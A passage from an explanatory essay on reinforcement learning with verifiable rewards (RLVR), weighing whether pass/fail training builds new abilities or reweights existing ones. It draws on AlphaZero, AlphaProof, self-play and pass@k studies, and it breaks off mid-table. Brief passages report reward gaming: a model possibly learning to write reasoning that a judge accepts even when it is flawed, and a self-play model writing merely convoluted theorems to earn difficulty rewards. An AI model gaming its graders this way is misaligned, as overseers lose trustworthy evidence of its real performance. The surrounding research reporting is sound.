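| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 196 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |

The larger Instruct model got more than twice the share of the full gain from training slightly fewer parameters. Morris and colleagues found the same trend across the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, and suggest that models with trillions of parameters might need to train only a handful for many tasks. Size isn't the only factor, though. The specialised maths model also has 7 billion parameters, but got much less from training 196. The shares are approximate because the "before" and "full training" scores come from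 the other team.

### What the 208 bits leave out

The 208 bits in these 13 parameters are only the length of an edit to one particular model. That model, Qwen2.5-7B, takes up about 120 billion bits, and its pretrained weights supply the directions that TinyLoRA recombines. The random matrices aren't tailored to any task, so they contain no information about the answers, but anyone applying the edit needs them as well as the model.

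Finding the edit also took much more information than storing it. Each GSM8K run used 90,000 verdicts. At each adapter size, Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three random seeds and kept the best rate. This tuning multiplied the number of verdicts used, but it hardly changes the length of the edit, because naming one rate out of seven takes under three bits.

A few bits can specify a useful edit when many different edits would work. If one in 1,000 random settings of the 13 parameters gave the same improvement, picking out a good one would take only about 10 bits. This may well be true of a model already close to solving the problems. Millidge would take this as showing how well verdicts are aimed, but someone who thinks RLVR merely switches on existing abilities would expect the same result.

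Morris and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They suggest that the model may already have the knowledge, and that only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers.

### How much of the gain needs verdicts

Lin and colleagues tested that idea by trying to reproduce the gain from RLVR without using RLVR. Qwen3-0.6B can reason at length, but their prompt discouraged this by inserting an empty section where the reasoning would normally go. During the 40 steps of RLVR, the average response grew from 585 tokens to more than 2,000.

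Lin and colleagues then used the untrained model's ungraded attempts to find the direction in which a small change to its parameters most affects its output. A single shift in that direction made responses about four times as long and raised held-out accuracy by 13.8 points, roughly half of RLVR's gain. They used an RLVR-trained model to decide how far to shift, so the result still relies on some information from verdicts.

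Six such directions accounted for 15.7 of the 26.4 points. The rest of RLVR's update added another 8 to 12 points and made the model better at recovering from errors inserted into its reasoning. So RLVR did more than lengthen the answers, though the prompt had given it an unusually obvious habit to restore.

Random rewards are another control, because they carry no information about which answers are right. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used them in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, where they trained successive versions of the open model OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. For the version from the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3. A later version, after a little mid-training, started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average, with four of eight runs reaching 59% or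 more.

Nearly all of the first version's improvement came from the verdicts, but the second could improve a lot without them. The effect of random rewards was erratic, and they made some later versions worse. A large gain from RLVR therefore doesn't show how much the model learned from the verdicts unless there is a control, such as training with random rewards.

Even when a model needs correct pass/fail feedback to improve, the feedback may only reinforce things the model can already do. In Chaudhry's experiment, correct rewards raised accuracy from 67.3% to 78.7%, while one run with random rewards lowered it to 47.7%. Yet the base model could solve 98 of the first 100 test problems given 64 attempts at each.

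Akgül and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual tokens. RLVR changed the model's first choice at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the new choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens. They also replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. Because both models always picked their most likely token, this procedure wrote out the trained model's answer and so necessarily matched its accuracy exactly.

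Small changes at each position can still add up to a solution the base model would almost never write. If the base model has a 0.2 probability of making each of ten choices, the probability that it makes all ten is about one in ten million. The token counts therefore fit both views, as the adapter results do.

### An experiment that could separate the two readings

A better test would use a task whose solution can't have appeared in the model's pretraining data. Researchers could invent a procedure for rewriting strings of symbols and choose its rules at random, so that describing them takes a known number of bits, such as 50, 500 or 5,000. Each problem should depend on only a few of the rules, so that the model sometimes passes from the start. They would then train adapters of several sizes, using random rewards and shifts like those of Lin and colleagues as controls.

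If RLVR can only switch on existing abilities, scores should stay close to what guessing achieves, whatever the adapter's size. If verdicts can teach the model something new, scores should rise well above that, and longer sets of rules should take more verdicts to learn. A 208-bit adapter couldn't store a random 500-bit set of rules, so adapter size would at last give some indication of how much the model had learned.

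A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because a model on a fixed training budget may not use the bits it gets, as Yueksel found with small transformers. Researchers would have to check whether longer training or a better order of problems changed the result.

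## The view that search with a checker can build new abilities

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the clearest case of a program building new abilities. It started with random moves, learned only from the rules and its own games, and became stronger than any human player at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). According to the fourth view of RLVR, a language model could learn in a similar way wherever a program can check its answers.

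### Playing against an equal

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes training a separate neural network for each game. Each network started with random parameters and played against itself. When a game ended, the program scored it +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

After nine hours of training, the chess network played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and won 28 and drew the other 72. The shogi network won 90 of its 100 games against the champion program Elmo. During training, the chess network also found the 12 most popular human openings on its own. Although the method was general, the skills were specific to each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

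Self-play keeps game results informative because a copy of the same network is always an equal opponent, so each side wins about half of the decisive games. A beginner who played only the chess engine Stockfish would lose every game and learn almost nothing from the scores. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, explained to Dwarkesh Patel that Go's rules also give White about seven extra points to make up for Black moving first. In chess, results become much less informative once two strong copies draw nearly every game.

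### How search produces a target for every move

The network takes a board position and returns a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, plus an estimate $v$ of the final result. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. A simulation favours moves that have a high probability, that the search has rarely tried, or that have led to good positions so far. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the final result, and the program averages that estimate into the value of every move along the path. If the simulated game ends, the program uses the true result given by the rules instead.

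The number of simulations that pass through each possible next move gives a second set of probabilities, $\pi_a$, which is usually better than the network's first guess. Training then reduces

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the game's actual result. The first term trains the network to predict results, and the second trains it to choose the moves the search preferred. The last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small, with $c$ setting how strongly.

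Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the sacrifice keeps leading to good positions, so the search gives it 600 of the 800 simulations. The training target for that move is now 75%. Like a worked solution, this correction identifies a particular move in a particular position, but no person supplied it. The improved network then guides the next search, which produces better targets. Early in training, the search is reliable only near the end of a game, where simulations can reach a real result, so the network has to learn to judge late positions before earlier ones.

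RLVR as DeepSeek practised it has no equivalent of $\pi$, since every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

Even with such targets, the game results themselves could convey surprisingly little:

| Game | Self-play games | Most bits per result | Most bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 1.58 | 70 million |
| Shogi | 24 million | 1.58 | 38 million |
| Go | 21 million | 1 | 21 million |

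A result with three possible values can convey up to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The total for Go is about 2.6 megabytes, only four times the maximum for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pass/fail results. With that feedback, a network went from random moves to superhuman play.

There were far more move-level targets. Training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, for a total of about 2.9 billion, or roughly 65 per chess game. Naming one of the 4,672 moves in AlphaZero's chess encoding takes up to 12.2 bits, though most of those moves are illegal in any given position. The table's totals don't include these targets because the search computed them.

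### Information gained by computation

The rules of chess determine the best move in every position. A computer with unlimited time could find it by following every continuation to the end and working backwards, assuming that each player chooses the best option. This program, called minimax, is short. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the rules fit in a few hundred bytes, while AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters.

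Bits in the usual sense, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of information, measure uncertainty for an observer who can compute without limit. If $M$ is the best move in position $s$ and $R$ is the rules, then

$$H(M \mid R, s) = 0$$

AlphaZero had the rules from the start, so in Shannon's sense it had nothing to learn about good play.

Real computers can't run minimax on a whole game of Go. Jang puts the number of possible lines of play at very roughly $361^{300}$, which has 768 digits. For a player with limited computing power, the best move is as unknown as a fact nobody has told them. The two prime factors of a 600-digit number are unknown in the same way, though anyone could in principle work them out from the number itself.

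This is consistent with the limit of one bit per verdict, since the observer in that proof also had unlimited computation. But it makes the limit a poor guide to subjects where the answer follows from what the model already has, such as mathematics, where the axioms determine which proofs are valid, or games, where the rules determine which moves win. The limit matters much more when the answer depends on facts that no computation can supply, such as what a particular user wants or whether a drug works.

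### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Let $X$ be the data and $T$ a limit on running time. Among all programs $P$ that assign probabilities to possible data within that limit, take the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

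Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program. The epiplexity $S_T(X)$ is the length of the best program, $|P^*|$. The remaining bits, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, are the part that looks random to this learner.

High epiplexity requires patterns that take a long program to capture. A page of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a very short one that gives heads and tails equal odds on every toss. A page that repeats "01" also has almost none, because a short program predicts it perfectly.

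One of the paper's experiments uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

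| Rule | What happened in training | Epiplexity | Apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The models learned it almost at once | low | low |
| 30 | The models made no progress | low | high |
| 54 | The models kept improving slowly | high | medium |

For an observer with unlimited computing power, the final row contains no new information under any of the rules. The models could learn a lot from the data rule 54 produced, but rule 30's data was only noise to them, even though both took the same amount of computing to generate.

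That is good evidence that computation can create learnable structure from a tiny set of rules. It's weaker evidence about RLVR, because these models learned by predicting data and received no rewards. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero as an example but don't measure its epiplexity. They also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will help with a particular task. Rule 30 shows why more computation isn't enough by itself, so a system that trains on its own output also needs a way to find problems like rule 54.

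### Models that set their own tasks

A language model has no opponent of equal strength, but it can try to set itself tasks of the right difficulty. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model invent and solve programming tasks. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model must work out one from the other two. Running the program in Python checks the answer, so nobody has to write an answer key.

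The model earns a reward for proposing a task only if some but not all of its attempts to solve it succeed. The reward is $1 - \bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, except that a task with no successes earns 0. With eight attempts at a task with pass rate $p$, the average reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$. This is highest at a pass rate of about 26%, where each pass/fail verdict still provides 0.82 bits of information.

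Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on three coding benchmarks from 56.6 to 61.6. Its average on six maths benchmarks rose from 23.9 to 39.1, though none of its training tasks came from a maths collection. Overall, it scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. Larger models gained more, with overall scores rising 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

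These gains don't show that the model built new abilities. "Zero" refers to the tasks, and every model in the study was already pretrained. The scores come from a single answer per problem, so they can't show whether coverage grew. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen models also improve on maths benchmarks when the rewards are random. Llama-3.1-8B, which responds less to random rewards, improved only from 16.0 to 19.2, while ordinary RLVR on curated problems reached 20.5.

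The tasks a model sets itself also tend to get worse over long runs. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that a model rewarded for difficulty eventually learns to write problems that are merely convoluted. They worked in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In a run that rewarded only difficulty, over 80% of the invented theorems by the end had conclusions made of several statements joined by "or".

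To address this, they based each invented problem on one the model hadn't yet solved, and had a copy of the model score it for relevance and clarity. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 3,323 theorems for 200 rounds. Within 80 rounds, the model had solved more of the theorems than their best version of ordinary reinforcement learning was projected to ever solve, based on a curve fitted to that version's progress. The projected ceiling was 7% higher with invented problems, and the ceiling estimate varied by about 1.1% when they dropped half the data.

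After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had also solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. But the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and the large one only four, so this comparison is less informative than the one with ordinary reinforcement learning. The process also still involved people, because the researchers read the invented problems during a long trial run and rewrote the scoring instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

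Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, used no pretrained model and started with two networks with random parameters. One wrote short programs, and the other learned to predict the programs' output byte by byte. The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by emitting random bytes, much as the cellular automaton rule 30 does. They instead rewarded programs whose output pushed the second network further in the direction it had recently been learning.

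With more computing, the second network became steadily better at predicting real text, images and music, though it had trained on none of them. Progress was much slower when the programs came from a fixed distribution. Reweighting can't explain the result, because there was no base model that could already have had the ability. But the second network learned by ordinary next-token prediction, and reinforcement learning was used only to choose its training material. Somewhat better text prediction also falls far short of the ability to write or reason.

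### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to formal mathematics and is the closest thing to AlphaZero for language. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A 3-billion-parameter network suggests the next step of a Lean proof and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses both outputs, as AlphaZero's does in chess.

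AlphaProof started with a lot of human help. The network was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then learned from about 300,000 individual steps in human-written proofs. Unlike chess, which always starts from the same position, mathematics needs a supply of problems, so another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but even false statements were good practice because the system tried to disprove statements as well as prove them.

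Reinforcement learning then took the equivalent of 80,000 days on one of Google's TPU chips. After this training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations each. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the base models caught up with the trained ones when given more attempts. AlphaProof's result is therefore some of the best evidence that training with a checker can do more than reweight answers a model could already produce.

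For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated millions of variants of the problem and trained on those before trying again. These are the percentages solved:

| Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam (university) problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

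Hubert and colleagues credit the extra training with solving problems that search alone could not. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the result in the last row took 1,000 times as much computing as the longest search. Search gained about 4 percentage points on the Olympiad problems for every tenfold increase in computing. If that trend had continued, search with the same amount of computing would have reached about 56% on the Olympiad problems and about 53% on the Putnam problems. Search might well have levelled off before then, but these figures don't show whether it would have.

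At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. For each of the three, it trained on variants of the problem for two to three days. It failed to solve the other two, both of which were combinatorics problems.

### The 2026 proofs of open problems

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved two conjectures that, unlike olympiad problems, had no known solutions. One was the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The other was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard methods give is NP-hard, and so almost certainly infeasible for large cases.

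OpenAI reported the local smoothing result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A model found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed a day later. The Unique Games proof also has a Lean version. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

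So the models didn't copy these proofs from their training text, and the proofs are correct. They show that AI systems can now produce mathematics that experts had sought for decades, but not how much of that ability came from RLVR, because a finished proof doesn't reveal how a laboratory trained its model or how many attempts the search made. Even a base model with a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof on each attempt would probably find it in a few million attempts, and a checker would pick it out from the failures.

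A proof that is new to mathematicians may also be one the base model could already produce, which is the question that matters for the reweighting view. Testing this would require running the base model with the same search and the same budget. Without that comparison, the 2026 proofs are strong evidence of what search with a checker can achieve, but only weak evidence about which part of the system was responsible.

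### The reweighting side's reply

Someone who thinks RLVR only reweights can accept AlphaZero's results and still deny that they carry over to RLVR. In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhimin Zhao (2026) argues that successes such as Go depended on special conditions, including objective scoring, a bounded set of solutions and dense feedback. In Go, the feedback is dense only because of search, which needs a perfect simulator that can freely return to any earlier position. AlphaZero could finish 44 million games of chess in nine hours, but nobody can replay Patel's court cases and new businesses that way.

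Language also offers far more options than Go. A game of Go has at most 362 choices per turn over some 300 turns, whereas a reasoning attempt may choose from 100,000 tokens 10,000 times. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play for language models, adds that rewards are sparse and that the environment is open-ended language. A language model can't start from nothing as AlphaZero did, because random tokens will practically never produce a proof, whereas two random Go players will still produce a winner.

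These points count against extending the argument to messy real-world work, but much less against applying it to mathematics and code, where a computer can restart a problem any number of times. Lean also breaks a proof into steps that a search can try one at a time and undo. Zhao's own ranking of tasks by the quality of their feedback puts formal proof in the top class, where progress should be predictable.

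The other part of the reply is that a proof found by heavy sampling may already have been within the base model's reach. For AlphaZero this is true only in principle. If each position has 30 legal moves, a random player has about one chance in $10^{59}$ of matching 40 of AlphaZero's moves in a row, so no practical amount of sampling would find them. The reply is strong for Yue and colleagues' base models, which caught up with the trained models within a few hundred attempts. AlphaProof falls between these cases, because it started with a capable network but its earlier versions still couldn't catch up with later ones by searching longer.

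## Whether training lets a model solve problems its base model could not

The four views differ first on whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. On ordinary maths benchmarks, the problems a model can no longer solve after training usually outnumber the ones it has become able to solve. On invented tasks that combine skills a model already has, several teams have found large gains that the base model couldn't match even with hundreds of extra attempts. Some of the difference comes from the tasks, and some from how researchers count solved problems.

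### What pass@k counts

Yue and colleagues' finding that base models overtake their trained versions relies on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. This measure counts lucky guesses, which favours the base model because its answers are more varied. It also shows only the net change in problems solved, so a trained model can score lower than its base model even if it solves some problems the base model could not.

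The result also depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. A problem with a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 2.5% chance of being solved in 256 attempts and a 56% chance in 8,192. A study that allows 256 attempts would probably put the problem outside the base model's coverage, while one that allows 8,192 would probably put it inside.

Sampling settings also affect the results. Many of these studies use a temperature of 0.6 and, at each step, keep only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside that group can never be sampled, even if the model gives it some probability. The cut-off removes more options from a trained model, because training has concentrated its probability on fewer tokens.

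### Requiring correct reasoning as well

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to remove the lucky guesses. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written before it) are correct. If $D$ of $G$ attempts meet both conditions, the score for a problem is

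$$\text{CoT-pass@}k = 1 - \binom{G-D}{k} \Big/ \binom{G}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts in which no attempt is fully correct. Ordinary pass@k uses the same formula with the number of correct answers in place of $D$.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR on about 17,000 maths problems with whole-number answers. An 8-billion-parameter language model checked each chain of thought several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late to be in the base model's training data. On MATH-500, the base model could reach nearly every answer with correct reasoning if given enough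 attempts, and training did not improve results on Minerva.

The judge is the weak point because, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the trained model may simply have learned to write reasoning in which the judge finds no errors. They read cases where a model had reached the right answer but the judge had rejected all its reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections. This guards against marking the base model too harshly, but it doesn't measure how often the judge accepted flawed reasoning from the trained model. Yue and colleagues did a much smaller check by hand that pointed the other way. They found valid base-model reasoning on five of six AIME problems.

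Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time, and half of a model's attempts are sound. The pass rate is 55%, so sound attempts have an average advantage of +0.35 and flawed ones −0.35, and training makes sound reasoning more common. This works only while some attempts fail. After about 400 steps, the model passed most training questions almost every time, which left no learning signal. On a typical question, about 30% of its right answers still came with faulty reasoning.

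The argument is compatible with reweighting, because sound reasoning has to appear before training can favour it. The team's results on code are harder to explain by reweighting, and no judge is needed to check them, since a program seldom passes its tests by luck. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, trained by RLVR from a distilled model, kept a higher pass@k than its starting model at up to 1,024 attempts on most of six versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark. For a second trained model, the advantage at large k came entirely from medium and hard problems.

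### Longer training and an invented programming language

According to Wen and colleagues, Nvidia's ProRL team attributed the negative results to earlier experiments staying within one domain and stopping before real exploration could begin. ProRL's long training extended coverage on some puzzles that its starting model handled badly, including two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. But the team also acknowledged losses in pass@k. Wu and colleagues counted 36 problems gained and 163 lost for the same model, which suggests that the expansion was confined to a few kinds of task.

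For a cleaner test, Sun, Cao and colleagues built DELTA, a collection of programming problems sorted into families (*RL Grokking Recipe*, 2025). One family is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. A program can remove the colour at the front of the tape and branch on it, or add a colour at the end. It must accept only robots whose tape meets some condition, such as containing green, green, red, blue, blue. The team invented both the text language for these programs and the problems, so neither can have been in any model's pretraining data.

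Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the family's 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. After training, it solved all of them. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, its average pass rate before training was very probably below 1 in 4,000, so training did much more than make an occasional success frequent.

Training on pass/fail verdicts alone failed in DELTA because the model had no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed, which raised its rate of complete solutions from zero to below 1%. They then switched to pass/fail rewards. The model barely improved for about 450 steps, then quickly went from rare successes to near-perfect scores, a pattern researchers call grokking. DELTA is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities, but weaker evidence that pass/fail verdicts can do so alone, because the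 partial credit supplied information that a single pass or fail doesn't. The same recipe failed on a harder Manufactoria family.

### Combining functions the model already knows

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), used only pass/fail rewards. The team wrote 25 functions that transform strings of text and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 deletes repeated neighbouring characters, turning "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts « and » around each character. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives "«a»«b»".

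Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned what each function does, by fine-tuning on its own correct worked examples with the definitions removed. From then on it saw only names. The researchers divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on pairs from one group, and tested it on combinations from the other. A Level 3 problem applies three functions in a row. These are the approximate percentages correct on single attempts:

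| Second stage of training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR on single functions | under 25 | near 0 |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts at pairs | 15 | under 3 |
| RLVR on pairs | 64 | 27 |

So the model learned a way of combining functions that carried over to longer chains and to functions it had never combined in training. RLVR training on single functions as well as pairs gave similar results.

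The pass@k results showed both patterns in the dispute. On Levels 1 and 2, the trained model's lead over its starting model shrank as the number of attempts (k) grew, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On harder levels the lead widened, and at Level 5 it rose from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found no expansion partly because they trained and tested on problems the base model could already solve, so training put little pressure on the model to learn anything else.

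Before this training, most of the model's wrong answers on Level 3 ignored the combination, for instance by applying only one function. Afterwards none did, and its main remaining mistake was getting an individual function wrong. The skill of combining functions also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Training on pairs of string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only if the model had separately learned the basics of Countdown.

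The starting model, however, already solved about 5% of Level 3 problems on a single attempt, so it could sometimes combine functions before any RLVR. *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that this prior ability may be essential. In its tests on chained algebra problems, RLVR extended a model's ability from two-part chains to chains of three to five parts if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, RLVR brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. *Select and Improve* describes this finding as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The two results would be consistent if Llama had learned the general idea of nested functions in pretraining, which is likely for a model trained on a lot of code.

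### How far combination extends

Practising skills separately usually doesn't teach a model to combine them. On the maths benchmark *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each but rarely solved problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills helped much less with combined tasks.

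DELTA contains an exception, in which Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate problems for features such as gravity, rotating boxes and moving boxes. The model then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features, up from almost none. They suggest that code is easier to combine because joining two modules often takes no new idea.

Models also seem to learn more than how to continue for longer. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew each Countdown solution as a tree, with one branch for each smaller calculation. Models trained by RLVR solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and puzzles whose trees had unfamiliar shapes. They mastered balanced trees, where the work splits evenly, before lopsided ones.

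For larger models, the evidence so far is more about accuracy than coverage. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined prompts so that the answer to one problem became an input to the next. Compared with RLVR on the original problems, training on two-problem chains raised accuracy on three-problem chains from 46% to 74% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the base model could have solved the same chains with enough attempts.

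### Experiments with known pretraining data

A common weakness of these experiments is that nobody knows everything a commercial model saw in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) avoids this by controlling every stage of training on artificial reasoning problems built from known basic operations. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left the model room to improve and the new problems were at its "edge of competence", meaning difficult but not out of reach. Adding a mid-training stage, with the same total computing, improved results on the hardest unfamiliar problems by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone.

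In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then trained it using only a pass/fail reward for the final answer. The model solved new problems that its pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning on successful attempts helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. This is some of the strongest evidence that training can expand what a model can solve, because the researchers could check every rewriting step and knew exactly what the model had seen. However, the experiment used a tiny artificial world, a limitation that Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge in their own work.

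The edge-of-competence condition would explain much of the conflict. The base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments could already solve most of the benchmark problems within a few hundred attempts, so training could reduce coverage far more than it could increase it.

### Problems that enter and leave coverage

In 2026 several teams returned to ordinary maths to test whether losses on some problems were masking gains on others. Suqin Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (complete passes through the training set). They tracked the model's performance on 976 other problems, with 256 attempts at each.

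Their explanation for the losses starts from how little pass@k gains once a problem has become solvable. If a problem's pass rate is $p$, a small increase raises pass@k at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the derivative of pass@k with respect to $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For $k = 256$, this is 256 when $p$ is zero and less than a trillionth when $p$ is 1/8. So once a model gets one of eight training attempts right, further practice on that problem adds practically nothing to pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. On two harder benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

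The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of the 976 problems. The trained model solved 70 of these at least once after two epochs, and 38 after 20 epochs. By the end of the run, it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems the base model had solved.

Suqin Yuan and colleagues checked how much of this could be luck. Suppose a problem's pass rate never changed, and it had $c$ successes in total across the two evaluations. The chance that all of them fell in the later one is

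$$\binom{256}{c} \Big/ \binom{512}{c}$$

That is 50% for one success, 3% for five and under 1% for seven. Their counts for the final model break down as follows:

| Successes in the evaluation that had any | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 61 |
| 2 to 4 | 14 | 59 |
| 5 or more | 3 | 32 |

If training had changed nothing, luck would on average have produced as many gains as losses in each row. Losses outnumber gains by too much for luck to explain, so the net decline is real. The gains are less certain. The paper notes that 68 problems entered coverage at two checkpoints in a row, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a problem's pass rate stays at 1 in 256, the base model has a 37% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and the problem then has a 63% chance of looking solved at each later checkpoint.

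A second experiment supports expansion more directly. The team trained only on problems where all eight attempts failed. Group-relative training provides no signal when every attempt fails, so they gave each failure a reward of −1, which makes the sampled wrong attempts less likely and leaves more probability for everything else. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both harder benchmarks. Their finished method, which gives most weight to problems with few or no successes, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. But it tied on one and led by only 0.2 points on another, and its largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, amounts to three problems out of 30 in a single training run. The results clearly show that the method preserves coverage, but they are weak evidence that it adds much.

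### Why easy and borderline problems disappear

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attribute the losses to pretraining. In a small experiment, they pretrained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then continued training it with pass/fail rewards. This network lost coverage, while one that started the reward stage with random parameters did not.

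They argue that RLVR keeps a pretrained model so close to its starting point that its behaviour changes almost in a straight line:

$$z_\theta(x) \approx z_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta z_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $z$ is the set of scores from which the model calculates its token probabilities, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are its parameters before and after training. The KL divergence between the real model and this approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four published RLVR models, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning. A model that the approximation fits well relies on features it already has, which help most with problems it already finds easy.

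This doesn't prove that RLVR adds nothing. A straight-line approximation fits any sufficiently small change, and small changes to each token's probability can add up over a solution thousands of tokens long.

The choice of problems made a visible difference. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different parts of the MATH collection for 512 steps and measured pass@128:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
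|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
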